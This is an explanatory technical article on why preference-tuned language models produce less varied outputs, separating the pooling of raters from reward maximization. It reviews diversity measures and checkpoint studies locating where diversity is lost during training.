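# Why preference-tuned language models become uniform: separating the pooling of raters from the maximization of reward

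## How preference tuning works and the two ways it can narrow a model

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgments about which of two responses is better. Human raters usually supply the judgments, though another model can do so instead. This stage comes after the model has learned to predict text, and it does much to turn the model into a chat assistant. It also seems to narrow what the model produces. Researchers have repeatedly found that tuned models give more similar answers than the models they came from, and that minority views often disappear altogether. This loss of variety is called homogenization, and it must be measured against a stated baseline, such as the untuned model or a human population.

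*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss" to illustrate how people can want different things from a chatbot. Some would like a reply that draws on their faith ("May the love and support of your faith bring you strength"), while others would prefer a secular one ("Remember that healing takes time"). Suppose 60 of every 100 raters prefer the secular reply. A model that mirrored the raters would give that reply 60% of the time. Critics of tuned models complain that they would give it nearly every time. The question is which step of training removes the influence of the other 40 raters.

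Such splits are common. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, showing each of them 20 everyday chatbot prompts with four possible replies, and found wide differences in the values people preferred within every country. They then scored 21 language models on the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of the human scores. Because the survey compares people with finished chatbots, it can't identify which part of training caused the gap. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of replies to open-ended prompts, and the raters often disagreed about which reply was better. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes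 that paper's evidence on how alike models' outputs are, which is separate from the raters' judgments.

### From a base model to a tuned one

Training starts with a base model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a distribution a policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes three phases of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train the model further.

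Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. Developers train the base model on good examples of the job they want done, such as dialogue or summarization.

In the next phase, the SFT model answers each prompt more than once, and raters pick the better answer of a pair. This already limits the result, because raters can choose only among the replies they are shown. Zhang and colleagues sampled replies from current models in sets of four and found that, averaged across models, only 15% of the sets contained a reply expressing traditional values. If raters never see such a reply, handling their votes more carefully afterward cannot recover it.

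Developers then turn the choices into numbers. They train a reward model, typically the SFT model with an extra output layer, to give each response y to a prompt x a single score r(x, y). The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the probability of a rater preferring response a to response b depends only on the difference between their rewards:

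P(a preferred to b | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, a) − r(x, b)]))

Two responses with equal rewards have an even chance of being chosen, and a gap of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With plenty of raters, the best-fitting gap between the two replies to the grieving user is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41.

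That gap of 0.41 would be the same whether every rater picked the secular reply 60% of the time, or 60 raters always picked it and 40 never did. The training data records a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, but not who chose. The reward model therefore receives only the pooled preference, the share of all judgments that favour one response over the other. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the voting theory behind these methods, points out that the standard approach treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth.

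In the last phase, reinforcement learning changes the model so that it earns more reward. Developers add a penalty for straying from the model they started with, usually the SFT model, which serves as the reference policy. Writing π for the policy in training and π₀ for the reference policy, the objective is:

maximize: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The average runs over prompts and over the responses that π itself produces. KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average of log(π/π₀) over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is there to keep the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and to preserve variety.

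This objective has a known solution, which nobody needs reinforcement learning to write down. The exact optimum, meaning the policy that solves the problem perfectly, is:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z and leaves the odds between them, a form that GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use to work out when an optimum can be diverse at all:

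π(a | x) / π(b | x) = [π₀(a | x) / π₀(b | x)] · exp([r(x, a) − r(x, b)]/β)

The tuned model's odds between two responses are the reference policy's odds times a factor that grows exponentially with the reward gap. If both responses have the same reward, their odds don't change, whatever β is, so a response that was rare relative to the other before tuning stays just as rare relative to it.

Throughout, β multiplies the penalty, so a smaller β ties the model less closely to the reference policy and makes optimization stronger. Some papers multiply the penalty by 1/β instead, including the one by Halpern and colleagues and *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026). Their β rises as optimization gets stronger, and a β of 0.1 in the formulas above corresponds to a β of 10 in theirs.

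*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. This multiplies every reward gap by 10 to 100 before the exponential is applied. At β = 0.1, if the reference policy gives both replies equally often, the secular reply that 60% of raters prefer makes up about 98% of the model's responses.

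The exponential also magnifies mistaken gaps in reward. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models' scores follow average human ratings less closely among replies that people rate about equally. Part of that drop is expected, since replies of similar quality leave less variation to track. But some of the small gaps that training magnifies will be fitting errors that don't reflect a majority preference among raters.

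Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which rearranges the formula for the exact optimum to express a response's reward as β · log(π/π₀) plus a term that cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula compares two responses to the same prompt. Training the language model to predict the raters' choices with this expression leads, in the ideal case, to the same optimum without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO still pools the raters and still has a β.

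### Whose judgments, and how hard

There are two quite different changes a developer could make to this pipeline in the hope of getting the religious reply back.

One intervention changes whose judgments are merged. The developer fits one reward to the raters who prefer secular replies and another to those who prefer religious ones, keeps β and everything else the same, and compares the outcome with that of a single pooled reward. The difference is the aggregation effect, meaning the effect of using one reward for raters who disagree, at a fixed strength of optimization. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports an intervention of this type. Its data consist of 971 comparisons from 60 simulated raters, divided equally into groups that prefer concise, detailed or technical answers. The method keeps the groups' signals separate during reward learning while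 the base language model stays fixed. Simulated raters with programmed preferences differ greatly from people, but they let the researchers know exactly who belongs to each group, which real datasets rarely allow.

The other change keeps the reward fixed, pooled or not, and varies how hard training maximizes it, through β or the number of training steps. The resulting difference is the optimization effect. Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of a cultural-value disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism, and varied only the training pressure. With more steps or a weaker penalty, the trained side became increasingly dominant in ordinary use. The models also got worse at taking the opposite side when told to. In most of these runs, every training label favoured the same side, so there was no disagreement to pool, and the growing dominance there must have come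 from optimization.

Pooling and maximization are easy to confuse because both can lead to a model that gives the majority's answer, and the finished model alone does not show which was responsible. They also depend on each other. Pooling alone does not remove the 40 raters' view, since a reward gap of 0.41 preserves the 60–40 split, and weak enough optimization would give the model roughly the same split. If each group has its own reward, hard optimization need not remove that view either, because it produces two one-sided models, one for each group. The ordinary pipeline pools first and then maximizes hard, and undoing either step may restore the religious reply. Dierking and colleagues accurately describe, in one sentence, how tuning can amplify a slight majority in pooled data into a strong preference for the majority view, but that sentence does not separate the contributions of the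 two causes.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trace the problem to reward learning. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but never reaches the reward model. They prove that when hidden context is present, fitting a single reward ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. Their example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather read about other things than the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts the students who need it.

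Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, trace the problem to reward maximization. Suppose 51% of raters prefer one response to another, and the reward model captures that split perfectly. A model trained to maximize this reward with no penalty will give the majority's response every time. They argue that adding the usual KL penalty does not remove the bias, even when the reward model fully represents human preferences. They contrast this with earlier work that blamed the use of a single reward for a varied population.

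Both arguments can be right because they concern the loss of different information, as the Pell Grant case shows. Suppose 80% of the customers are high-income, income alone determines what each customer prefers, and a developer has tuned the chatbot gently enough to reproduce the 80–20 split. The chatbot would then mention the grant in about one in five conversations, but regardless of the customer's income, so about four in five low-income customers would still not hear of it. Weaker optimization can preserve the proportion of raters who wanted something, but it can't recover which raters they were, because pooling discarded that information before the optimization began.

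A developer who blames pooling will look for different data or a different reward model. The data must at least record which rater made each choice, as Zhang and colleagues' preference dataset does. Siththaranjan and colleagues replace the single score for each response with a distribution of possible scores, which distinguishes a response that divides raters from one that they all find mediocre. A developer can go further and use a separate reward for each group, but then someone has to decide which reward applies to which user, or how to mix them, and preference data can't settle that.

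A developer who attributes the narrowing to reward maximization can keep the data and change the training objective. GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards of all responses above a quality threshold so that they are equally probable at the optimum. Although this changes the rewards, it is an optimization remedy because it does not change how raters are pooled. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the probability the model currently gives it, which removes the advantage of already being common. Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a term that directly rewards variety. Slocum and colleagues split the penalty in two, so that one weight controls the variety of the output and another controls how closely the model follows the reference policy.

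Researchers who favour these remedies disagree about the KL penalty. Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to it, and Xiao and colleagues trace the bias to it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* instead attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. Much of the disagreement comes from what each compares the penalty with. Having the penalty preserves more variety than having none, because without it the model would converge on the highest-scoring response. But it does badly compared with a penalty designed to reproduce the raters' shares, since at the usual small β it leaves the majority far over-represented, and at any β it carries over the reference policy's own tendencies.

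## Choosing what counts as lost diversity and how to measure it

The aggregation effect and the optimization effect are both differences in some measured quantity, so an experimenter has to choose that quantity before training. The choice matters because the same tuned model can be less varied than its base model, match a population's opinions exactly, and still give a one-sided answer every time.

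### Compared with what

Suppose 70% of a city's residents want more car-free streets and 30% don't. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses this example to show how many things "representing people's views" can mean.

A natural way to measure what tuning changed is to compare the tuned model's answers with the base model's, which requires samples from both but no opinion survey. But the base model's mix of answers comes from its training text, and nobody chose that mix to represent public opinion. Suppose 70% of people favour car-free streets. If the base model favours them in half its answers and the tuned model in 70%, tuning has reduced variety but made the model more representative.

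Another possible standard is the population's own split. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a model distributionally pluralistic if its distribution over answers matches that of a target population. It also defines Overton pluralism, named after the "Overton window" of views considered reasonable in public debate. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers, including both the 30% view and the 70% view.

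| Tuned model's behaviour | Less varied than a 50–50 base model? | Matches the 70–30 residents? | Covers both views in each answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes in 70% of answers, no in 30% | Slightly | Yes | No |
| Yes in half, no in half | No | No | No |
| Sets out both sides every time | Yes, all answers take the same line | No | Yes |

The bottom row describes real models. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, drew five answers to each of 434 controversial questions from Llama 2 and from its chat version, and had GPT-4 sort the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly picked a side. The chat version answered "both" much more often, and its position varied much less from sample to sample.

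Llama 2 is an old model, and getting a judge model to label an answer "both" is a fairly easy test to pass. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead had 1,208 American participants write down their views, vote on one another's statements and rate how well eight models' answers represented them. The votes sorted participants into opinion groups, and a view counted as covered if its group gave an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. On average, the models covered only 35% to 41% of the views on a question, while covering exactly one view per question would have scored 17%. So an answer can present two sides and still leave most groups feeling unrepresented.

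Measuring coverage also requires deciding how much rare views count. On gun control, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six positions. An answer that reflects two of them, one held by 61% of participants and the other by 5%, scores 2/6, or 0.33, if all positions count equally, and about 0.66 if each counts in proportion to its supporters. Wu and Bodhwani add that coverage needs a second measure, the share of the model's positions that people hold, because otherwise a model could raise its score by inventing positions.

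The population is usually the most useful standard for separating pooling from maximization, since comparing the model with it shows how far the model has exaggerated the majority. But a single overall distance from the population can be small even when the model has dropped a minority's answer. In one of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, 70%, 20% and 10% of a group choose three different answers, and the model gives those answers 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. The model never gives the smallest minority's answer, yet the total variation distance, the amount of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions equal, is only 0.1.

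In their other example, two groups of equal size favour an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, but a model predicts 0.2 for the first group and 0.8 for the second. Both the people and the model split 50–50 overall, even though the model is off by 60 percentage points for each group. An experimenter who wants to see the effect of pooling therefore has to record answers group by group.

Comparisons with base models have a practical problem too, because base models often fail to answer the prompt at all. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, gave models from three families 22 tasks with many checkable answers and counted the distinct valid ones in 100 attempts. When the prompt contained only a description of the task, base models averaged about 6 and the developers' instruction-tuned versions about 12. When it contained three examples instead, the averages were about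 37 and 21. Whether tuning gained or lost variety depended on how the researchers wrote the prompt. (How much of a measured loss is just the removal of wrong answers needs a calculation of its own.)

The comparison with human and other known target distributions was more one-sided. The instruction-tuned version was further from the target than the base model in 20 of the 21 pairings of model family and dataset.

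### Viewpoints, wordings and requests

Losing a viewpoint is different from losing ways of expressing it. Dierking and colleagues assign every response to one viewpoint and calculate a viewpoint's share by adding up the probabilities of its responses. The probability of a response is then its viewpoint's share multiplied by the response's probability among those expressing that viewpoint. The second factor determines the diversity within a viewpoint.

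Training can change either factor without changing the other. Dierking and colleagues prove this for a modified training objective that maximizes reward as usual but keeps the viewpoint shares close to a target chosen by the developer. At the optimum, the probabilities of all responses expressing the same viewpoint are scaled by the same amount, so their relative frequencies are exactly what ordinary reward maximization would produce. If ordinary reward maximization collapses ten religious replies to a grieving user into one, restoring the religious view as a minority view in this way does not bring back the other nine.

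Within-viewpoint diversity can collapse even when all raters have the same preferences. Suppose ten secular replies to that user are equally likely under the reference policy, and every rater picks the same one over any of the others 55% of the time. The reward gap is the logarithm of 55/45, about 0.2. At β = 0.1, the exact optimum gives the favourite about 45% of the probability, up from 10%, and each of the others about 6%. Sharpening caused this entire shift, because there was no disagreement to pool. But real raters also disagree about length and tone, so pooling could still contribute to a loss of variety within a viewpoint.

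Researchers also have to decide whether to measure a model's default behaviour or what it can do on request. For example, a model that recommends recipes with meat until a user mentions being vegan has a narrow default but can easily adapt. Dierking and colleagues measure the two separately. They present an everyday decision with two possible actions, one for each side of a cultural value, and average the results over both orders of the options. They use a neutral prompt to measure the default. To measure steerability, they use a prompt that describes one side as a principle and tells the model to follow it, and they count a question as steerable only if the model complies for both sides. They also test whether the model can identify which action fits which side, which helps to distinguish inability from refusal. Their one-sided training reduced both default diversity and steerability, but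 a model can lose one without losing the other.

Showing that a model changes its answers on request isn't enough to show that steering works. Suppose 80% of a group favours an option that the model chooses 60% of the time by default. When told to answer as a member of the group, the model chooses it every time. It has moved 40 points but is still 20 points off, now too high instead of too low. Wu and Bodhwani therefore measure steering by how much closer the instruction brings the model to data from the people concerned.

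Examples, like instructions, can steer a model, but instruction tuning seems to make them less effective. Sorensen and colleagues showed models earlier answers from a person or process and tested how well they predicted the next one. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and skill in the same format, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The tuned models could still learn from examples in general, but the examples were less able to override what the models would otherwise predict.

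### What each instrument misses

Lexical measures count how much wording the responses share. They are easy to compute, but they can show diversity rising while the responses grow more similar in meaning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 outputs per prompt from successive versions of the open model Olmo 3. On story prompts, a measure of distinct word sequences more than tripled, from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final reasoning model, while the average distance between the stories' meanings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Response length can also distort lexical measures. In Lake and colleagues' data, the word overlap between answers to the controversial questions doubled from 0.17 to 0.36, but the answers also grew from an average of 37 words to 412, and long answers will share more common words whatever position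 they take.

The distance in meaning comes from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. Researchers most often report the mean distance over all pairs of responses, but this average can't distinguish a few very different ideas from many moderately different ones. For example, 16 responses that repeat two ideas eight times each, with the ideas at the maximum distance of 1, have a mean distance of 0.53. A set of 16 distinct responses, each at distance 0.5 from all the others, has a mean of 0.5 and so appears slightly less diverse.

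The Vendi score handles this case better. It divides the table of pairwise similarities between responses by the number of responses, then takes the exponential of the entropy of the resulting eigenvalues. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) interprets the score as the effective number of distinct outputs. The score is 2 for the two repeated ideas and about 7 for the 16 separate ones.

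Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures by building collections of 10,000 items that differed only in how many categories they contained, how evenly the items were spread, or how far apart the categories were. Mean pairwise distance did poorly on real sentences, and they advise against using it. The Vendi score did better, and Graph Entropy did best overall. But none of the 21 responded to only one kind of difference, so a fall in any of these scores doesn't show whether a view has disappeared or only become rarer. The embedding model also affects the results. Mean pairwise distance tracked evenness weakly with one embedding model and strongly with another. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* found that its conclusions held across five embedding models, but other researchers would still have to check their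 own.

Two replies on opposite sides of the car-free question share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so an embedding may well place them close together. Natural language inference (NLI) classifiers address this by judging whether one text contradicts or follows from another. Karouzos and colleagues found that on prompts about contested values, Olmo's reasoning model had 78% less embedding diversity than the base model, but its answers still contradicted one another on balance. They could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of positions or incoherence.

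The most direct way to estimate viewpoint share in free text is to have a judge model classify the stance of each response. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a test built from 3,810 arguments on 100 debate topics, found that models recognize stances reliably but overcount opinions by splitting one opinion into several. They also misread texts that concede a point before rebutting it, as many careful chatbot answers do. A short list of positions fixed in advance should limit the overcounting. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used a judge model to predict how well represented each participant would feel, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores. That is accurate enough for screening models, though the researchers still want people to make the final assessment.

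With multiple-choice questions, an experimenter can skip the judge and read the model's probability for each option. Wu and Bodhwani warn that these probabilities, the share of sampled answers that choose each option, and the percentages a model reports when asked are different quantities. Experimenters should pick one and use it for every model they compare.

### Collision probability

For questions with fixed options there is a simple measure of spread. Draw two answers to the same prompt independently. If the model gives answer a with probability π(a), both draws are a with probability π(a)². Adding this up over the possible answers gives the collision probability, the chance that the two answers coincide:

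C(π) = Σ π(a)²

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares models with people by the collision ratio R, which is the model's collision probability C divided by the population's. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself more than people repeat one another, and a ratio below 1 means its answers are too spread out. For the residents, C is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and its inverse, 1.72, is the effective number of answers. A model that says yes 95% of the time has C = 0.905, so R = 0.905/0.58 = 1.56. A model that says yes half the time has C = 0.5, so R = 0.5/0.58 = 0.86.

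Ratios from different questions aren't directly comparable, because the maximum depends on how people's answers are split. On this question the ratio can't exceed 1.72, even if the model never answers no, while on a question that splits people evenly ten ways it could reach 10. Also, a model that answers no 70% of the time has a perfect ratio of 1, because its answers are as divided as people's, even though most people answer yes.

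The measure mixes the two levels of diversity when it is applied to whole responses. If no response expresses more than one view, the overall collision probability is the sum, over viewpoints, of the squared viewpoint share times the collision probability within that viewpoint. If each side of the car-free debate has ten equally likely wordings, C is 0.58 × 0.1 = 0.058. A model that drops the minority view and keeps all ten majority wordings has C = 0.1 and R = 1.72. A model that keeps the 70–30 split but uses only five wordings per side has R = 2. By this measure, losing the view held by 30% of the residents is a milder collapse than losing half the wordings on each side. To study minority views, one has to group responses by viewpoint before counting collisions.

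Long texts are rarely identical, so Skobelev and colleagues also allow partial matches, scoring the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1. With embedding similarity, this amounts to mean pairwise distance with the scale reversed, and it has the same weaknesses.

Their theory explains why a model trained on limited data can look collapsed when nothing in its objective favours collapse. Imagine training many times, each time on a fresh sample of people. Let p be the population's distribution and b the bias, the amount by which the average trained model differs from p. Then:

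average C(model) = C(p) + variance between runs + Σ b(a)² + 2 Σ p(a)b(a)

Variance and squared bias can only raise the collision probability. Suppose the true split is 70–30, and half the runs end at 90–10 and half at 50–50. The runs are right on average, but their collision probabilities are 0.82 and 0.50, which average 0.66 rather than 0.58. The final term can have either sign. It is negative when the model puts too little probability on popular answers, and it can outweigh the other two. If every run ended at 50–50, the squared bias would add 0.08 and the final term would subtract 0.16. Skobelev and colleagues trained 10,000 small models on each of two artificial languages with known probabilities and found both excess repetition and excess spread.

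### Whether collapse is inherent

Some researchers have taken the uniformity of language models' outputs as a sign that it is unavoidable. Skobelev and colleagues tested this on three large opinion surveys, the General Social Survey, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. They told four small instruction-tuned models which demographic group to answer for, and compared the models' probabilities for the answer options with real responses from that group. Three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, depending on the survey. The fourth model's ratio started close to 1.

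The researchers then fine-tuned the models on individual people's answers. Small amounts of data sometimes moved the ratio further from 1, and the model that had started near 1 on the General Social Survey rose to 2.22. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. It stayed close to 1 when they compared the models with respondents whose answers they had not used for training or for deciding when to stop it.

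A median ratio of 1 doesn't mean the answers are right, as the reversed majority shows. The real model that started near 1 had a median total variation distance from the human answers of at least 0.32 before fine-tuning, as did every other model. After fine-tuning on all the data, the distance was between 0.06 and 0.11, so the models had learned which answers people give as well as how much people vary.

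Others have found that the improvement carries over to new material. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on the answer shares for some opinion questions and tested it on others. The average distance from the human distribution was 0.22 before tuning and 0.13 on the unseen questions afterwards. Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens all the model's distributions together, reduced the distance only to 0.17. This suggests that the model's distributions were too sharp and also ranked some answers wrongly. However, a version tuned on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost its creative abilities on other tasks. Sorensen and colleagues fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on a broad mix of data and tested them on separate datasets. The average divergence from the target distributions fell from 0.228 to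 0.069, the same level they reached starting from base models.

At least for short answers, these results are strong evidence against the claim that language models are inherently unable to reproduce human variety. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap in collision probability can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the population to the model, so a model close enough to the human distribution must also have about the same spread. The guarantee weakens for long responses because small divergences at each word add up, and once the total passes 1, the bound no longer limits the gap.

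None of this clears preference tuning. Supervised fine-tuning on people's answers aims at the human distribution itself, so more data brings the model closer to it. Preference tuning aims at the exact optimum of a reward objective, which is usually somewhere else. Skobelev and colleagues separate the two sources of error by adding and subtracting the collision probability of that optimum:

average C(model) − C(population) = [average C(model) − C(optimum)] + [C(optimum) − C(population)]

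The first bracket contains the errors from finite data and imperfect training. The second comes from the objective, and no amount of data removes it. They offer the split as a way to account for the gap and didn't test it. In the car-free example, with an even reference policy, β = 0.1 and a reward that perfectly captures the 70–30 preference, the exact optimal policy answers yes 99.98% of the time. The second bracket is then 0.42. If training stops early, at 95% yes, the first bracket is about −0.09 and the total gap is about 0.33. The training error offsets part of the collapse, so training the model better would move it further from the residents' 70–30 split. At β = 1 the optimum is 70–30 and the second bracket is zero.

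## Finding the training stage at which diversity is lost

The last calculation for the car-free question assumed a reference policy that gave both answers equally often. Real reference policies have already been through pretraining and usually supervised fine-tuning, and either stage could have made them one-sided. Pooling and reward maximization act only during preference tuning, so if a viewpoint vanished earlier, neither of them removed it, and changing the reward or β does not address the cause.

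Diversity lost early also tends to stay lost. If SFT leaves the religious reply to the grieving user with a probability of 5% and the raters like both replies equally, the exact optimum keeps it at 5%, and the finished model looks as if the raters had rejected it.

Finding the stage at which diversity is lost should come first, and it requires no further training. The experimenter collects the copies of the model that the developer saved after each stage (checkpoints), samples from each with the same prompts and settings, and measures the diversity of the outputs in the same way. The drop in diversity from one checkpoint to the next is the loss at the later stage. Few developers release intermediate checkpoints, so most of the evidence comes from a handful of open model families.

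Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) started this line of work with *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, using about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries and a β of 0.05. They also tested models that other researchers had tuned to follow instructions. They drew 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs, and after reinforcement learning these were substantially less varied than the SFT model's. On some measures, outputs for different inputs also grew more alike. These results showed that preference tuning removes diversity, but because the baseline was the SFT model rather than the base model, the researchers could not determine whether SFT had already removed more.

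### One recipe, two sets of data

Karouzos and colleagues extended the comparison back to the base model. They tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, with 16 outputs per prompt. One checkpoint is the base model, and six come from two lineages that went through the same three stages, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, on different data. The Think lineage reasons at length before answering, and its SFT data consists of about 2.3 million worked answers from just two teacher models. The Instruct lineage answers directly, and its 2.2 million SFT examples come from a wider range of sources. The other six checkpoints, called RL-Zero, were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO.

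The figures below show how much the average distance in meaning between outputs changes at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's average distance. For the Think models, the distance is measured only between final answers.

| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | −38 | −23 | −5 |
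| PRISM (contested values) | −75 | −3 | +1 | −65 | −11 | −1 |
| WildBench (real users' requests) | −52 | −2 | +6 | −61 | −2 | −1 |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | −56 | −6 | −1 | −49 | −9 | −4 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −66 | −13 | 0 | −8 | −48 | −12 |
| XSum (news summaries) | −80 | −6 | +6 | −37 | −44 | 0 |

On average, nearly all of Think's loss of diversity came at SFT, while Instruct lost much of its diversity at DPO. They ended with similar shares of the base model's diversity, 38% and 34%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data affects when and how sharply a model loses diversity, but not how much remains at the end.

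The results on PRISM and WildBench matter more here than the averages, which obscure them, because these tasks are meant to show whether a model imposes a single perspective on contested questions. In both lineages, most of the diversity loss on these tasks occurred during SFT, before DPO began. A second measure, based on how often answers contradict one another, shows the same pattern for Instruct on PRISM, where it fell from 1.09 to 0.93 at SFT and finished at 0.95.

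Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62% of its diversity, rather than from the base model. Further training on broader data recovered a median of 40% of that loss, though on WildBench it reduced diversity slightly more. The 38% figure therefore doesn't measure the effect of broad data on a fresh base model. The breadth of the data is a plausible explanation for the difference between the lineages, but a clean test would fine-tune the same base model on each dataset separately.

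The other problem is that measuring losses as percentages of the base model's diversity makes later stages look weak. Suppose a base model splits evenly between two viewpoints, and SFT and DPO each multiply the odds in favour of the same one by four. SFT takes the minority viewpoint from 50% to 20%, and DPO takes it from 20% to about 6%. SFT appears to have removed 30 points and DPO only 14, although both changed the odds by the same factor. In Instruct, DPO removed 23 of the 62 points that remained, or about 37%. On PRISM it removed about a third. Anyone tracing viewpoints should compare the odds between stages as well as the shares.

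The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, and 95% on PRISM. This doesn't rule out reward maximization as a cause of lost diversity, because their rewards mostly check things like whether the answer to a maths problem is correct, and involve no human preferences. They also learned far less than Think. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they got between 50% and 61% right on the first attempt, against 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. On open-ended instructions from the Alpaca dataset, the RL-Zero model with the most general rewards lost about half its diversity, far more than the average loss. The RL-Zero results do show that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically make a model's answers uniform on topics unrelated to its reward.

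Think reasons before it answers, which could also have narrowed its answers. When Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the reasoning, the average distance on PRISM rose only from 0.091 to 0.102, but their per-task results show that diversity roughly doubled on all three summarization tasks. The summaries also got worse, so some of the new variety may just be bad summaries. Their report that diversity did not recover is fair for PRISM but too strong as a general claim.

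### Fewer wrong answers, or fewer right ones

A base model makes many different mistakes. Training that removes them will reduce diversity even if it leaves the range of good answers unchanged, and few people would object to that reduction.

Karouzos and colleagues measure the average distance between all 16 outputs on six tasks with checkable answers, then repeat the measurement on only the correct outputs. The drop in distance that remains among correct outputs is real narrowing, and the rest comes from the model giving fewer incorrect answers.

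On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the average distance between programs fell from 0.41 for the base model to 0.09 for the final Instruct model. Among programs that worked, it fell only from 0.12 to 0.09, so less than 10% of the loss was real narrowing. The figure was between 57% and 64% on maths problems, and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit.

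The calculation requires at least two correct outputs per prompt, which biases it somewhat. On HumanEval the base model was right only 18% of the time, so its score comes from the problems it solved more than once, presumably the easier ones. The tuned models' scores also cover many harder problems. Restricting the comparison to problems that both models can solve would fix this.

Contested questions have no answer key, so the same method can't be applied directly to PRISM. A judge model preferred the final Think and Instruct answers to the base model's more than 90% of the time, which suggests that some of the lost variety was poor writing or answers that missed the question. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which perspectives disappeared. One could have a judge model discard incoherent and off-topic answers, then compare the share of each viewpoint among the rest.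 If the incoherent and off-topic answers varied more than the others, a 65% loss at SFT measured without this step is an upper estimate of how much SFT narrowed the sensible answers.

### Convergence in the base model

If SFT causes most of the narrowing, it could be teaching the model a narrow set of answers or exposing one the model had already learned in pretraining. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that SFT exposes what pretraining had already narrowed.

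They started with Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, another open family, built on Meta's Llama 3.1. They drew 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints. For most prompts, the average similarity between responses was already above 0.7 after SFT, and the later stages raised it only modestly. The ranking of prompts by similarity also changed little from one stage to the next, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99, so the later stages weren't making responses uniform on a new set of prompts.

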